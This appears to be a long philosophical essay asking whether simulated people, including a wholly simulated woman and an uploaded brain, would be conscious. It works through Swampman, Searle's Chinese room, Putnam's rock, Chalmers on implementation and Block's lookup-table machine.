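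Millikan's more ambitious version of the reply is that the science of human psychology doesn't apply to Swampman. She thinks we can learn about human beings by studying a few of them because they share an ancestry, just as a student learns about frogs by dissecting one, whereas Swampman resembles the rest of us only by resembling Davidson. *What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, answers that Swampman can be informative without belonging to the same kind as us. When researchers disable part of an animal's brain and the animal performs a task as well as before, and in the same way, they infer that intact animals don't use that part for the task. Similarly, we can imagine away evolutionary history and ask whether cognitive science's explanations would work as well without it.

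Nora's case seems to show that some simulated people would be conscious even if no original brain had ever existed. The explanation of why she says her knee hurts relies on her simulated nerves, and it works regardless of where they came from. But the paper is about representation, and its method would settle the question about experience only if such explanations relied on experience.

Peters argues instead that the actual world has already contained creatures like Swampman. Suppose that a random mutation gives an animal a new brain state that occurs when a certain danger is present and makes her avoid it. She lives longer and has many offspring, who inherit the state. The state has a function in the offspring, because they have it as a result of what it did for their mother, but it has no function in her. If this was the first conscious state, on Dretske's theory her offspring feel something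 that she never felt, although she and they behave in the same way and may be alive at the same time. Peters concludes that on this theory consciousness would make no difference to behaviour, whereas surely it is the pain that makes you pull your hand off a hot plate. He adds that it doesn't help that evolution is gradual, because even a very slight first step would create this difference between the mother and her offspring.

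A defender of Dretske could say that the brain state moves the hand and that history only determines whether the state counts as pain. Similarly, a coin works a vending machine because of its size and weight, so a perfect forgery works just as well. This reply saves Dretske's theory from the objection, but it implies that whether the brain state hurts makes no more difference to the hand's movement than whether a coin is genuine makes to the machine. That is troubling because we would expect the hurting itself to move the hand.

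### A shorter history

Some philosophers have looked for a weaker requirement. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes that mental content depends on structures that persist for the right kind of reason. Something that began as an accident might meet this condition later. Tye suggested in 1998, before he changed his mind, that what a creature's experiences represent depends on what they track under normal conditions. These are the conditions the creature was designed for or, if nobody designed it, those in which it has been functioning well for long enough. On this view, Swampman could come to have experiences once he had functioned well for long enough.

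Peters objects with the example of another animal, who avoids a harmless slithery creature. Avoiding it wastes her energy, so her state doesn't contribute to functioning well and, on Tye's proposal, represents nothing. Then the slithery creatures catch a disease that would kill her. Avoiding them is now useful, so her state begins to represent them and, if it meets Tye's other conditions, becomes conscious. Infecting and curing the creatures could apparently start and stop her experience, even though nothing about her changes.

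This seems to me a nearly decisive objection to a theory of experience by ordinary philosophical standards, because nobody would accept that one animal stops feeling when another recovers.

This argument is much weaker against a theory of what mental states are about, because we already accept that something outside a person's head can affect that.

### What a thought is about and what it feels like

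This suggests a compromise, on which history helps to fix what thoughts and perceptions are about but has no bearing on whether anything is felt. Ned Block's Inverted Earth is the standard case for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* describes a planet just like ours, except that the colours of things are reversed and so are the inhabitants' colour words. Scientists knock someone out, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and take her there. The lenses cancel the planet's reversal, so everything looks normal to her when she wakes. Block argues that after enough time, perhaps years, her words and perceptions will come to be about the colours of her new surroundings, though things will still look the same to her. If so, how an experience feels is distinct from what it represents.

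Dretske's side can reply that the felt colours would change too, without her noticing. She wouldn't notice a change in what her beliefs are about either, and we accept that beliefs can change in this way. But it is hard to say what the changeover would be like. A word can refer partly to one colour and partly to another while its meaning shifts, but an experience drifting from blue to yellow would presumably have to pass through green, and nobody thinks she would experience green along the way. The encyclopedia entry offers two arguments for Dretske's side and concedes that they are not very strong. One of them assumes that felt qualities are represented properties, which is Dretske's first premise and the claim Block denies.

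Papineau agrees with Block on this point, although he holds a teleological theory of representation. According to the entry, he argued in 2014 that sensory states represent colours and shapes in the world, while the felt qualities belong to the person and stay the same when her surroundings change. A philosopher can therefore accept that evolution gives thoughts their content and still hold that Swampman feels. This view is also easier to believe than Dretske's theory, because it explains everything the water example shows without making an animal's pain depend on her mother's pain.

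### Three simulated women

These theories give different verdicts on the Nora who grew up in the simulation, the ready-made Nora with invented memories, and Simone's upload.

The Nora who grew up has been learning for thirty years. She learned the word "knee" from simulated people with simulated knees, so Davidson's reason for denying Swampman thoughts doesn't apply to her. Whether she has an evolutionary past is less clear. Millikan says that a dog must be born of other dogs, not merely be like them, and that a species continues because new genes are copies of old ones. The engineers might have made Nora's genome by shuffling genes they had read from real people, much as parents' genes are shuffled to make a child's. A chain of copying would then connect her eyes to those of ancestors who survived because they could see, and this might be enough to give her eyes a function. But if the engineers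 had worked out the same sequence from chemistry alone, there would be no such chain. On Dretske's theory, a Nora with copied genes might be in pain while a Nora with calculated genes felt nothing, even if their programs were identical.

Ready-made Nora is closer to Swampman. On Davidson's view, she has no thoughts when the machine starts but will acquire some as she deals with the people and things around her. If the engineers had to simulate much of her childhood to produce her memories, she already has part of a personal past. She has no ancestors, but she does have designers. Tye's 1998 proposal allows for design, so she could have experiences from the first moment, whereas Swampman would have to wait. Design wouldn't be enough for Dretske, who bases experience on natural functions rather than assigned purposes.

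The upload has the strongest claim to a history. Simulated Simone remembers a house because biological Simone lived in it and the scanner copied the memory, while Swampman's apparent memory matches Davidson's house by coincidence. If copying passes on a history, simulated Simone may inherit both the learning and the ancestry of biological Simone. Millikan could reject this, because she thinks the historical species determines which hardware has to perform the functions.

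The table sets out the verdicts, assuming that nothing except the past is in question.

| Requirement | Nora who grew up | Ready-made Nora | Simulated Simone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts need a personal past | Has thoughts | Has none at first | Has thoughts, if copying passes on a past |
| Experience needs an evolutionary past (Dretske) | Feels only if her genes descend from real ones | Feels nothing, if the engineers copied nothing | Feels, if copying passes on a past |
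| Experience needs a design or a period of functioning well (Tye, 1998) | Feels | Feels | Feels |
| Experience needs no past | Feels | Feels | Feels |

None of these requirements involves having an original. If someone scanned Swampman an hour after the lightning strike, the upload would have an original, a living man, but would still fail Dretske's test. The Nora with borrowed genes may pass it, although she has no original. So even Dretske's theory doesn't support the claim that Nora can't be conscious just because nobody scanned a brain to make her.

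### Brains that form by chance

Physics may provide something like Swampman. Some physical theories seem to imply that, under certain circumstances, large numbers of brains with memory traces will form by chance fluctuation. Most of these "Boltzmann brains" would probably be short-lived. Godfrey-Smith, who would need to hear more before believing in them, also mentions possible Boltzmann computers. A person simulated on a Boltzmann computer would be a pure sim, with no original brain and no engineers who built the simulation.

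A Boltzmann brain separates the question of history from the question of material. It has the same material and organisation as an ordinary brain, so a biological naturalist has no obvious reason to deny it experience, unless she thinks a brain needs a living body around it. But it has no past, and it may not last long enough to acquire one. Anyone who thinks it would have a moment of experience already accepts the history premise.

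Discussions of Boltzmann brains usually take for granted that such a brain could be conscious, and ask how any of us can know that she isn't one. The physicist Sean Carroll answers that believing one is a Boltzmann brain is "cognitively unstable", and Chalmers agrees. If I am one, my perception of the world is almost certainly an illusion, and I have to give up the physics that was my only reason for believing in such brains. Godfrey-Smith replies that this doesn't restore the confidence we started with, because if the brains are likely, many minds are following Carroll's reasoning to a false conclusion.

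On Dretske's theory, Boltzmann brains have no experiences because they have no ancestors, so anyone who can taste her coffee knows that she isn't one. This argument seems too easy, since it would let her rule out a cosmological hypothesis just by tasting coffee. A Boltzmann brain would also reason its way to the same conclusion, or at least its neurons would fire as though it had.

### Being wrong about one's past and one's body

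A Boltzmann brain would be wrong about nearly everything it seemed to remember, and so would ready-made Nora. She believes in a grandmother who never lived, and if the engineers ask what she is made of, she says flesh and blood. One might think that if she is wrong about being biological, she can't be trusted when she says she is in pain either.

The three women may not all be mistaken in thinking they are flesh and blood. Simulated Simone is wrong, because she got the word "flesh" from the biological Simone, who learned it from biological flesh. The Nora who grew up learned the word from simulated flesh. If that is what she means by it, she may well be right, especially if Chalmers is correct that virtual things are real. On Davidson's view, ready-made Nora means nothing by the word on her first day, so what she says is neither true nor false. The same would go for "my knee hurts". Her words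 would then be no evidence for or against her being in pain. Being unable to report pain doesn't rule it out, since babies feel pain they can't report.

Suppose, though, that ready-made Nora does have beliefs, and that most of her beliefs about her past are false. Godfrey-Smith mentions the film *Dark City*, in which something like an alien experiment resets people's memories about once a day. A man in that city can be frightened now even though he is wrong about what he did last week. The example shows that false memories alone don't make someone wrong about present experience, but it doesn't prove that Nora feels anything, since the man has a living brain.

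Ready-made Nora's false memories do make her wrong about past experience. In arguing that felt colours would stay the same on Inverted Earth, Block appeals to our memories of how the sky looked on earlier birthdays. Nora remembers birthdays too, but nobody ever saw those skies. If she says that her knee ached more last winter, she is wrong, because nobody had that ache. An interviewer should discount that part of her testimony. Her report "It hurts now" doesn't depend on those memories. It takes a second or two to say, but the machine is already running by then, so those seconds are part of her real past.

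Her belief that she is made of flesh is a different kind of mistake, because it is about what runs her computation. Aristotle made a similar mistake when he thought that the brain cooled the blood, and he could still tell when he had a headache. Nora would say that she was flesh and blood whatever the machine was made of, so her statement isn't evidence about the material. A sceptic can add that the same is true of her reports of pain, as it was of the fuel gauge. But neither this nor her false belief about flesh counts against those reports unless the sceptic first assumes that pain depends on the material. Nora's defenders can't appeal to her sincerity either, because she is just as sincere about the grandmother.

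## Is a simulated brain a mind at work or only a description of one?

Someone can deny that Nora feels anything, without appealing to her past, by arguing that the computer only works out what a conscious brain would do and never performs that brain's computation. This denies the performance premise, and the most familiar reason for denying it is Searle's. In 1980 he pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench us, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

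The comparison works for some things and not for others. *We are not living in a simulation*, a forum post that argues much as Searle does, imagines a program that models two spheres the size of Jupiter in orbit around each other. However accurate the program is, the computer exerts no more gravity than it does with the power off. One reader replies that some things are computations, such as multiplying 1,234 by 5,678. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator doing this gets 7,006,652 and really has multiplied the two numbers. In the same way, a computer that simulates someone turning over a coin at every 1 really does check whether the number of 1s is odd.

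So we need to know whether pain is more like rain or multiplication before we can use the storm as an objection. If pain is like rain, the sufficiency premise is false, and it hardly matters what Nora's computer performs. But if pain is like multiplication, a simulation of pain may well be real pain. In either case, the storm gives us no separate reason to reject the performance premise.

The post holds that experiences are physical phenomena, just as gravity is, and describes a machine that would have them. Suppose that the firing of synapses, the junctions between neurons, is all that matters for experience. A computer calculates when each synapse in a human brain would fire, and at those moments it sets off millions of tiny spark plugs arranged in the shape of a brain. According to the post, the array would then have human-like experiences, but the computer alone would not. This seems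 backwards, because no spark in the array causes any other. The computer triggers every spark, so the array has the shape of a brain without its pattern of causes and effects. If that pattern exists anywhere in the machine, it is in the computer.

### A simulation of nobody

The storm objection seems to need a real thing that the simulation describes. We can contrast a simulated storm with a real one that soaks people somewhere else. When the computer simulates Simone, the sceptic can say that it describes a real woman and that any pain it describes is hers, but there is no such woman for Nora's computer to describe.

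This doesn't defeat the objection, because meteorologists can also simulate a storm that never happened, and that simulation doesn't make anyone wet either. *We are not living in a simulation* defines a simulator as a physical device that helps an observer derive information about a *hypothetical* physical system. On that definition, the sceptic can restate her point by saying that the engineers are using the computer to work out what a woman would do and feel if she had Nora's genome and grew up in a world like Nora's. She can add that even if such a woman's knee would hurt, nobody is in pain, because no such woman exists.

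Still, the sceptic can't get far just by calling what the computer does a description. A description of a real woman can be wrong about her, but the program can't be wrong about Nora's knee, because there is no other knee to check it against. In this respect the program is more like a novel, whose author can't be mistaken about whether the heroine limps. The sceptic may welcome this comparison, but something can represent a thing that doesn't exist and also be a thing of that kind. If an architect's model of an unbuilt bridge spans a gap between two tables and a toy car can cross it, the model is also a small bridge. Whether it holds the car depends on the wood, not on what the architect meant it to represent. Similarly, the engineers' intentions may settle what their computer represents, but they don't settle what else is going on in it.

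### Simone on paper

The 2010 forum post about Simone tries to show that a computer simulating her brain would not be conscious. Its author had assumed it would be, but then noticed that the computer only does a very long series of calculations, which a person could do by hand. Suppose someone with pencils, paper and a calculator works out, atom by atom, how Simone's auditory system would respond to being asked whether she is conscious, and what she would then say. Eventually, the person works out that Simone says yes. The author didn't believe her, and thought that if the right pencil marks could create a consciousness, we might as well admit that consciousness is magic.

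In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, from the number of synapses in a brain and how often they fire, that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations for each second of its activity. At one operation a second, without rest, a single second of Simone's life would take between 320 million and 3.2 billion years. With fifty results to a sheet, even the lower figure would fill 200 trillion sheets, a stack about 20 million kilometres high, or some fifty times the distance to the moon. Simulating every atom would take far longer. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. At one operation per atom per step, one second would take 10⁴¹ operations, or about 3 × 10³³ years.

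These figures show that our intuitions about Simone on paper are worth little, though they don't show that she would be conscious. When we picture someone calculating at a desk, we imagine a few sheets of paper and an afternoon's work, which of course couldn't produce a mind. One reader of the post suggested speeding up the scene until we could hold a conversation with Simone. The person with the pencil would then be invisible, and we would see torrents of paper splitting and joining. Another reader turned the author's complaint around and asked whether it is any less magical for blobs of protein to produce consciousness by passing electrical impulses to one another.

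The author later conceded in a note that this may have been an argument from incredulity. The author had worked out what functionalism would imply and then treated the result as too weird to be true.

But the post also contains an argument that doesn't depend on incredulity. The author says the pencil marks mean nothing outside human minds, and that under another interpretation the same zeros and ones might be a five-day weather forecast for a city that doesn't exist. If that is right, Simone's computation is only something we read into the marks, not something that happens on the paper, and presumably the same goes for Nora and her computer.

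In a separate note, the author calls the post a rehash of Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself shut in a room with a rule book in English. When slips of Chinese writing come in, he matches the characters by shape and looks up which ones to copy out and send back. The book is so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He also considers a program that reproduces the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, a case very close to Nora's. He answers by imagining a man who follows a book of instructions to turn valves in a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but the man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks the pipes don't either.

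The man's ignorance doesn't settle much, because nobody expects the person who calculates Simone's brain to feel what she feels, just as nobody thinks a single neuron understands English. If anyone feels it, it is someone other than the man. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the room contains two computations, one in the man's brain and another among the marks on the paper. The man helps each mark lead to the next, but this doesn't make the second computation his, any more than two programs become one by running on the same computer. If the right computation is enough for a mind, we should expect two minds. Searle had already objected to replies of this kind that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and we don't want to conclude that it understands anything. So Chalmers has to explain why the marks on the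 paper perform the computation of a mind while the stomach doesn't.

### The rock and the wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that there is no such difference. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is a computation with a finite number of states and rules for moving from one to the next.

As Chalmers sets it out, the proof begins with an automaton that takes no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let *s*₁ stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ for those in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. Now let "*a*" mean being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "*b*" mean being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock goes through *a*,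 *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. Putnam adds that, by the laws of physics, each of these states causes the next. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, and with enough labels it would seem to work for thirty years of Nora's life.

Searle reached a similar conclusion in less detail. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he asked whether the brain is a digital computer, which he distinguished from whether the mind is a program. According to Chalmers, Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, under the right interpretation.

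If Putnam and Searle are right, the performance premise is true but doesn't distinguish Nora's computer from the desk it stands on, since both perform the right computation. A computational functionalist would have to either accept that the desk has the conscious experiences of every mind or give up the sufficiency premise.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a single run of the automaton, so nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules that this run never used. We can label the rock's states over four minutes ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD to match the string 1, 0, 1, 1, but the rock lacks counterfactual sensitivity, because it would have gone through the same states if the second digit had been a 1. Even the transitions it does make aren't reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone into an unlabelled state. Putnam's argument that each state determines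 the next relies on information about what will act on the rock in the following minute, and Chalmers objects that Putnam isn't entitled to use that information.

Another forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, observes that on Putnam's reasoning a list of whole numbers could implement any computation, since we can pair the first step with 1, the second with 2, and so on. But this pairing only lists the steps. Likewise, someone would have to know Nora's states before they could label a rock's states as hers, and the obvious way to find out is to run her somewhere else.

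Chalmers, however, describes how a rock with two added parts could meet both of his objections. One is a "clock", which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. The other is a "dial", which stays in whatever position someone sets it to. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial positions provide physical states for the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reaches. An object with both parts therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

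Adding inputs helps less than one might hope. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and records all its inputs, by the same sort of labelling it implements the second. By this standard, two people who behaved alike would have the same mind as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

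Chalmers solves this problem by giving the states parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list [*S*¹, *S*², …, *Sⁿ*], and a separate rule for each item determines its next value from the current list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each item has its own region in the system, and the regions affect one another as the rules prescribe for every combination of values they could have. If Nora's list has an item for each neuron, her computer must have a region for each neuron, and a change in one region must change others as the rules prescribe. Rocks, walls and stomachs don't have regions connected in this way.

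Someone could still cheat by having each region keep a full record of what every region had been doing, then choosing labels for the records that fit the rules. But with three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. With as many regions as a brain has neurons, they would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's time. Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large systems shouldn't count as implementations, but he admits that his definition doesn't exclude them.

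So there is a fact about which computations a thing performs, although it may perform several and an observer can choose which to talk about. This answers the argument about Simone's pencil marks. Even if someone could read them as a weather forecast, the marks depend on one another as her neurons do, whether or not anyone knows what they stand for. If we replaced the number for one neuron, the person with the pencil would get different results for the neurons connected to it, then for the neurons connected to those, and so on, just as Simone's brain would have responded to the same change. A reader of the post objected that this chain of causes is weak, because no human being would let squiggles drive her through so many steps. That is a fair point about the calculation on paper, which would fail as soon as the person with the pencil got bored, but it doesn't apply to a computer, in which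 a voltage on a wire reliably causes the next step.

An undated blog post, *The Computational Model of Consciousness is Ill-Defined*, tries to revive the worry with an example about language. It describes a program that emulates a person and prints "I'm happy", and an invented language in which everything the program prints describes sadness. The program is the same in either language, so the post concludes that nothing objective determines what the program feels. This is a good objection to the view that a program's feelings depend on what its outputs mean to a reader. But in a full run of Nora, the state that makes her say that her knee hurts also makes her shift her weight to the other leg and dread the stairs, and reading her words in another language changes none of these connections.

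### Do the parts of a computer interact as neurons do?

Chalmers's definition is so strict that Nora's computer might not meet it. In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) grants for the sake of argument that anything with the right structure is conscious, and asks whether a computer acquires that structure by simulating a brain. A simulation can represent a brain by solving equations about it, describing an imagined system that resembles it, or producing pictures of it. None of these makes the computer similar to a brain. But engineers also learn about cars from scale models, which represent cars by physically resembling them. Beisbart asks whether a running computer resembles a brain in this way.

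He finds that it is, but only slightly. Suppose the computer prints a line of numbers for each moment of simulated time. Let *c*₁ be the state of the computer that causes the first line, *c*₂ the state that causes the second, and so on. Each line describes a brain state. If the simulation is accurate, these brain states follow one another in the same order as *c*₁, *c*₂ and the rest.

However, this matches only whole states with whole states, not their parts. In a brain, a neuron fires because of the neurons that connect to it. In an ordinary computer, the number for that neuron changes because of the contents of a few registers (small stores in the processor) and because of the program's instructions, which correspond to nothing in the brain. The number may also move from one part of memory to another. Beisbart calls the likeness "too thin" to support the conclusion that the computer is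 conscious. He adds in a note that the computer and the brain don't implement the same combinatorial-state automaton, at least if we divide each into its natural parts.

He also argues about what sort of property consciousness could depend on. Suppose the computer is conscious exactly when it is in one of the states that correspond to a conscious brain. These hardware states have nothing obvious in common, and it would be odd if such an artificial collection made the difference between feeling and not feeling. Suppose instead that only the hardware's natural properties matter. A computer simulating a brain hardly differs in these properties from one simulating a galaxy, so if the first is conscious, the second should be too.

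This last argument would also imply, wrongly, that a computer playing chess hardly differs from one sorting a mailing list. Their circuits do the same sorts of things, but only the chess computer responds to an attack on its queen. A difference in organisation can be real and have effects even if nobody could describe it in terms of voltages.

The point about the parts is harder to answer. Beisbart bases his result on the printout, and a comparison using the computer's memory would find more. If the engineers change the stored number for one neuron, the numbers for the neurons connected to it will also differ at the next step, as they would have if the neuron had fired. The effect passes through the processor, but neurons in a brain also affect one another through things that aren't neurons, such as the fluid between cells. The same reply applies to the homunculus in Chalmers's replacement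 story who does the work of every neuron and keeps written records of their states. An ordinary computer still sends all these effects through the same few circuits, while a brain has billions of separate paths. But if consciousness depends on that difference, it depends on more than which states would lead to which.

Chalmers foresaw the problem of numbers that move around. When a computer uses virtual memory, a value can be in different places at different times, and a pointer records where it is. He suggests two solutions but doesn't work out either. We might loosen the requirement that each item have its own region, or we might say that the computer implements a more complicated automaton that is related to Nora's in the right way.

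Beisbart restricts his argument to general-purpose computers. He allows that the similarity might be close enough if the engineers gave every neuron its own circuit and connected the circuits as a brain connects its neurons. The performance premise is therefore much safer if Nora runs on such a machine than on an ordinary computer.

### From simulating a brain to realising its organisation

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a machine must share with a brain. They define four relations that people often confuse.

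| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for those of another system | A weather model and a storm |
| Implementation | The machine's states correspond to those of a computation and follow its rules, for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers | A machine whose states match the computation only under an observer's ingenious code |
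| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the states are its own, meaning that the differences between them affect how it behaves | A circuit that switches at every 1 |
| Duplication | The machine has the same organisation as the other system and the same physical make-up | A second living brain just like the first |

Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on intrinsic realisation, which takes more than simulation but doesn't require duplication. They think people who say "a simulated brain is not a brain" often mean that the machine isn't a duplicate, which is true but doesn't show that it fails to realise the brain's organisation. A machine can both simulate a brain and realise its organisation, just as a model bridge can also be a bridge.

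To find out what computation a machine realises, one has to consider what would happen if someone changed something inside it. Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine with two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if the input is 1. The output is the new value of *x*. If both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the pair (*x*, *y*) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 0), then (0, 0), so the outputs are 0, 1, 0. If someone sets *y* back to 0 after the first step, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 instead. Any machine that realises this computation must contain something that plays the role of *y* and has the same effects when changed. A lookup table could give the right output for every series of inputs without containing such a thing.

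Kanai and Ma's main result concerns a brain *B* and a machine *M*. Let *K*(*P*) be the organisation of a system *P*, including how it would respond to changes, and let *Q*(*P*) be whether *P* is conscious and what its experience is like. The result assumes that *Q*(*P*) depends only on this organisation, so that *Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*)) for some rule *F*, and that *F* gives the same result for any two organisations of the same form. If *M* realises the organisation of *B*, then *K*(*M*) and *K*(*B*) have the same form, so *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*), and if the brain is conscious, the machine is too. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate, because the substance is in the definition of realisation and the assumption that consciousness depends only on organisation.

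In Nora's case there is no *B*, because the brain her computer would have to match never existed. The biological twin from the replacement argument could take its place, but she is only a possible woman, so the rule *F* would have to cover possible systems as well as actual ones. This is a modest requirement, because if consciousness depends on organisation as a matter of natural law, that law also determines what would be true in cases that never arise, just as the law of gravity determines how planets that never formed would have moved.

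Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their result doesn't establish that consciousness depends only on organisation, or that any digital computer realises the organisation of a human brain. They also say they haven't shown that biological details are irrelevant or that integrated information theory is false. Their definitions apply to deterministic systems that move in discrete steps between a finite number of states, whereas brains are continuous and noisy. For real brains and machines, they offer an approximate version. If two organisations differ by less than ε, the experiences that depend on them differ by less than *L*ε, where *L* is a constant. This holds only if a small change in organisation never makes a disproportionately large difference to experience, which they assume without argument.

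They do claim that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious now has to say which part of the brain's organisation it lacks. This is a reasonable demand of someone whose only objection is that a simulation isn't the real thing. But Nora's defenders also have something to explain, because their claim that her computer has everything it needs is hard to assess until we know how finely to compare the computer with a brain. Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and leave it open.

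The problem could matter a lot if Nora runs on an ordinary computer. Kanai and Ma describe another machine that gives the same outputs as their two registers for a limited number of steps, but uses new components for each step and never reuses them. No component serves as *y* throughout. They say that if consciousness requires a component that lasts, this machine lacks the organisation that matters. The same doubt could apply to Nora, because the number for one of her neurons can move from one part of the memory to another. Kanai and Ma could answer that a component needn't be a single piece of hardware, because they allow a combination of elements to count as a component. The number and the pointer that keeps track of it might together form a component that lasts.

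If each part of the simulation had to stay in a fixed place in the hardware for Nora to feel pain, the engineers could switch her pain on and off by changing how the operating system allocates memory, and she would complain about her knee in the same words throughout. That is a good reason not to require a fixed place. But Chalmers required separate regions to rule out false implementations like Putnam's, and he left open how far the requirement can be relaxed before it no longer rules them out.

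## Are the right answers enough to make someone conscious?

Questions about regions and components concern what happens inside Nora's computer, which the engineers never see. If they only wanted her answers, they could read them from a list without simulating anybody.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that works like this. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. On that view, a machine is intelligent if it can reliably pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

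A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a very well-funded team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one side talks sense. To give the replies some personality, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. In another version, the list is a tree with one stored reply for each course the judge's remarks could have taken. Either version can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

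He compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are excellent, but they are no evidence of how well he can play.

The method would also work for a whole body. Suppose that someone's eyes deliver only pictures made of black and white dots, like the ones in a newspaper. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time, and programmers could store a movement for each sequence. Nora's table could therefore cover everything her simulated body does, not only her interviews.

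Nobody could build the table for even a short interview. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a conversation of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words. With 850 choices for each of the 200 words, there are 850²⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 7.65 × 10⁵⁸⁵. The tree is smaller because only the engineers' ten remarks can vary while Nora's replies are fixed, but it still needs about 850¹⁰⁰ entries, or 8.7 × 10²⁹². The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store more than 10²¹² replies.

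Block knew about this problem and discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one.

The size of the table does matter if we treat good answers as evidence. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post, defends the Turing test on the ground that no machine could pass it by memorising replies. If that is right, engineers who have a long and sensible conversation with Nora can be sure that her replies don't come from a complete table. But they can't conclude that her neurons are being simulated, because a much smaller program could fake the conversation. Block himself suggests combining a modest number of stored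 replies with tricks such as changing the subject or complaining that the test is boring.

### Why functionalists can deny that the table is conscious

Block's conclusion is about thought, but a computational functionalist can say the same about experience, because the table doesn't perform Nora's computation. In the full run, she goes on limping when nobody is typing, while the table just stores the words "my knee hurts" beside a list of earlier questions and does nothing until the next question arrives.

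*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes a lookup table as a single IF-THEN step, with almost no inner workings for a theory of consciousness to apply to. The paper also warns against confusing computational functionalism with behaviourism, which is concerned only with what a system does. Kanai and Ma's definition of realisation excludes the lookup table for a similar reason.

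If this answer is right, two systems could give the same replies to every possible question although only one of them is conscious. Requiring counterfactual sensitivity to the questions wouldn't rule out the table, because it would still have given the right reply if the engineers had asked about her elbow instead. The table lacks a series of inner states, each of which helps to produce the next. So a functionalist can't argue that Nora is conscious simply because she says everything a conscious woman would say, and has to appeal instead to how Nora comes to say it.

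*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the first step, arguing against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. But the programmers can store whatever Aunt Bertha would have said, so it is hard to see what in that behaviour would reveal the lack during the hour.

Block doesn't think a system's inner process has to resemble ours for it to be intelligent. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he argues, we shouldn't call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He says only that the table's processing isn't rich enough, and admits that he can't say what the richness consists in. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a measure that might help. For a table, it divides the logarithm of the number of entries by the number of bits they take up. The odd-or-even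 table for four binary digits has sixteen entries of one bit each, so it scores log₂16 ÷ 16, or 0.25. For twenty digits, the table has 1,048,576 entries and scores only about 0.00002, although a circuit with two states could do the same job. The low score shows why the table is a poor way to solve the problem, but the measure is of efficiency, and there is no obvious reason why a less efficient mind should be less conscious.

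Block also doubts that a machine would think if it worked out what your neurons or elementary particles would do next. He writes that such a machine "is not doing philosophy" even when it behaves as you do when you do philosophy. If so, Nora's full run may be no better than the table. But he calls this part of his case incomplete, and the reason he gives in a note is that the causal relations among such a machine's states don't mirror those among our mental states. Whether that is true of Nora's computer depends on how its parts affect one another, and the table example doesn't help settle it.

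A few people think the table *is* conscious. According to *Re: Implementation* (hal, 1999), a message to a mailing list, the roboticist Hans Moravec held that a table made by running a conscious program is as conscious as the program. He thought the table contains so much information that one could work out every detail of the program from it, so the two are the same thing in different forms. *Re: Implementation* questions this because people can keep secrets all their lives, and a private thought that never affects any answer leaves no trace in the table.

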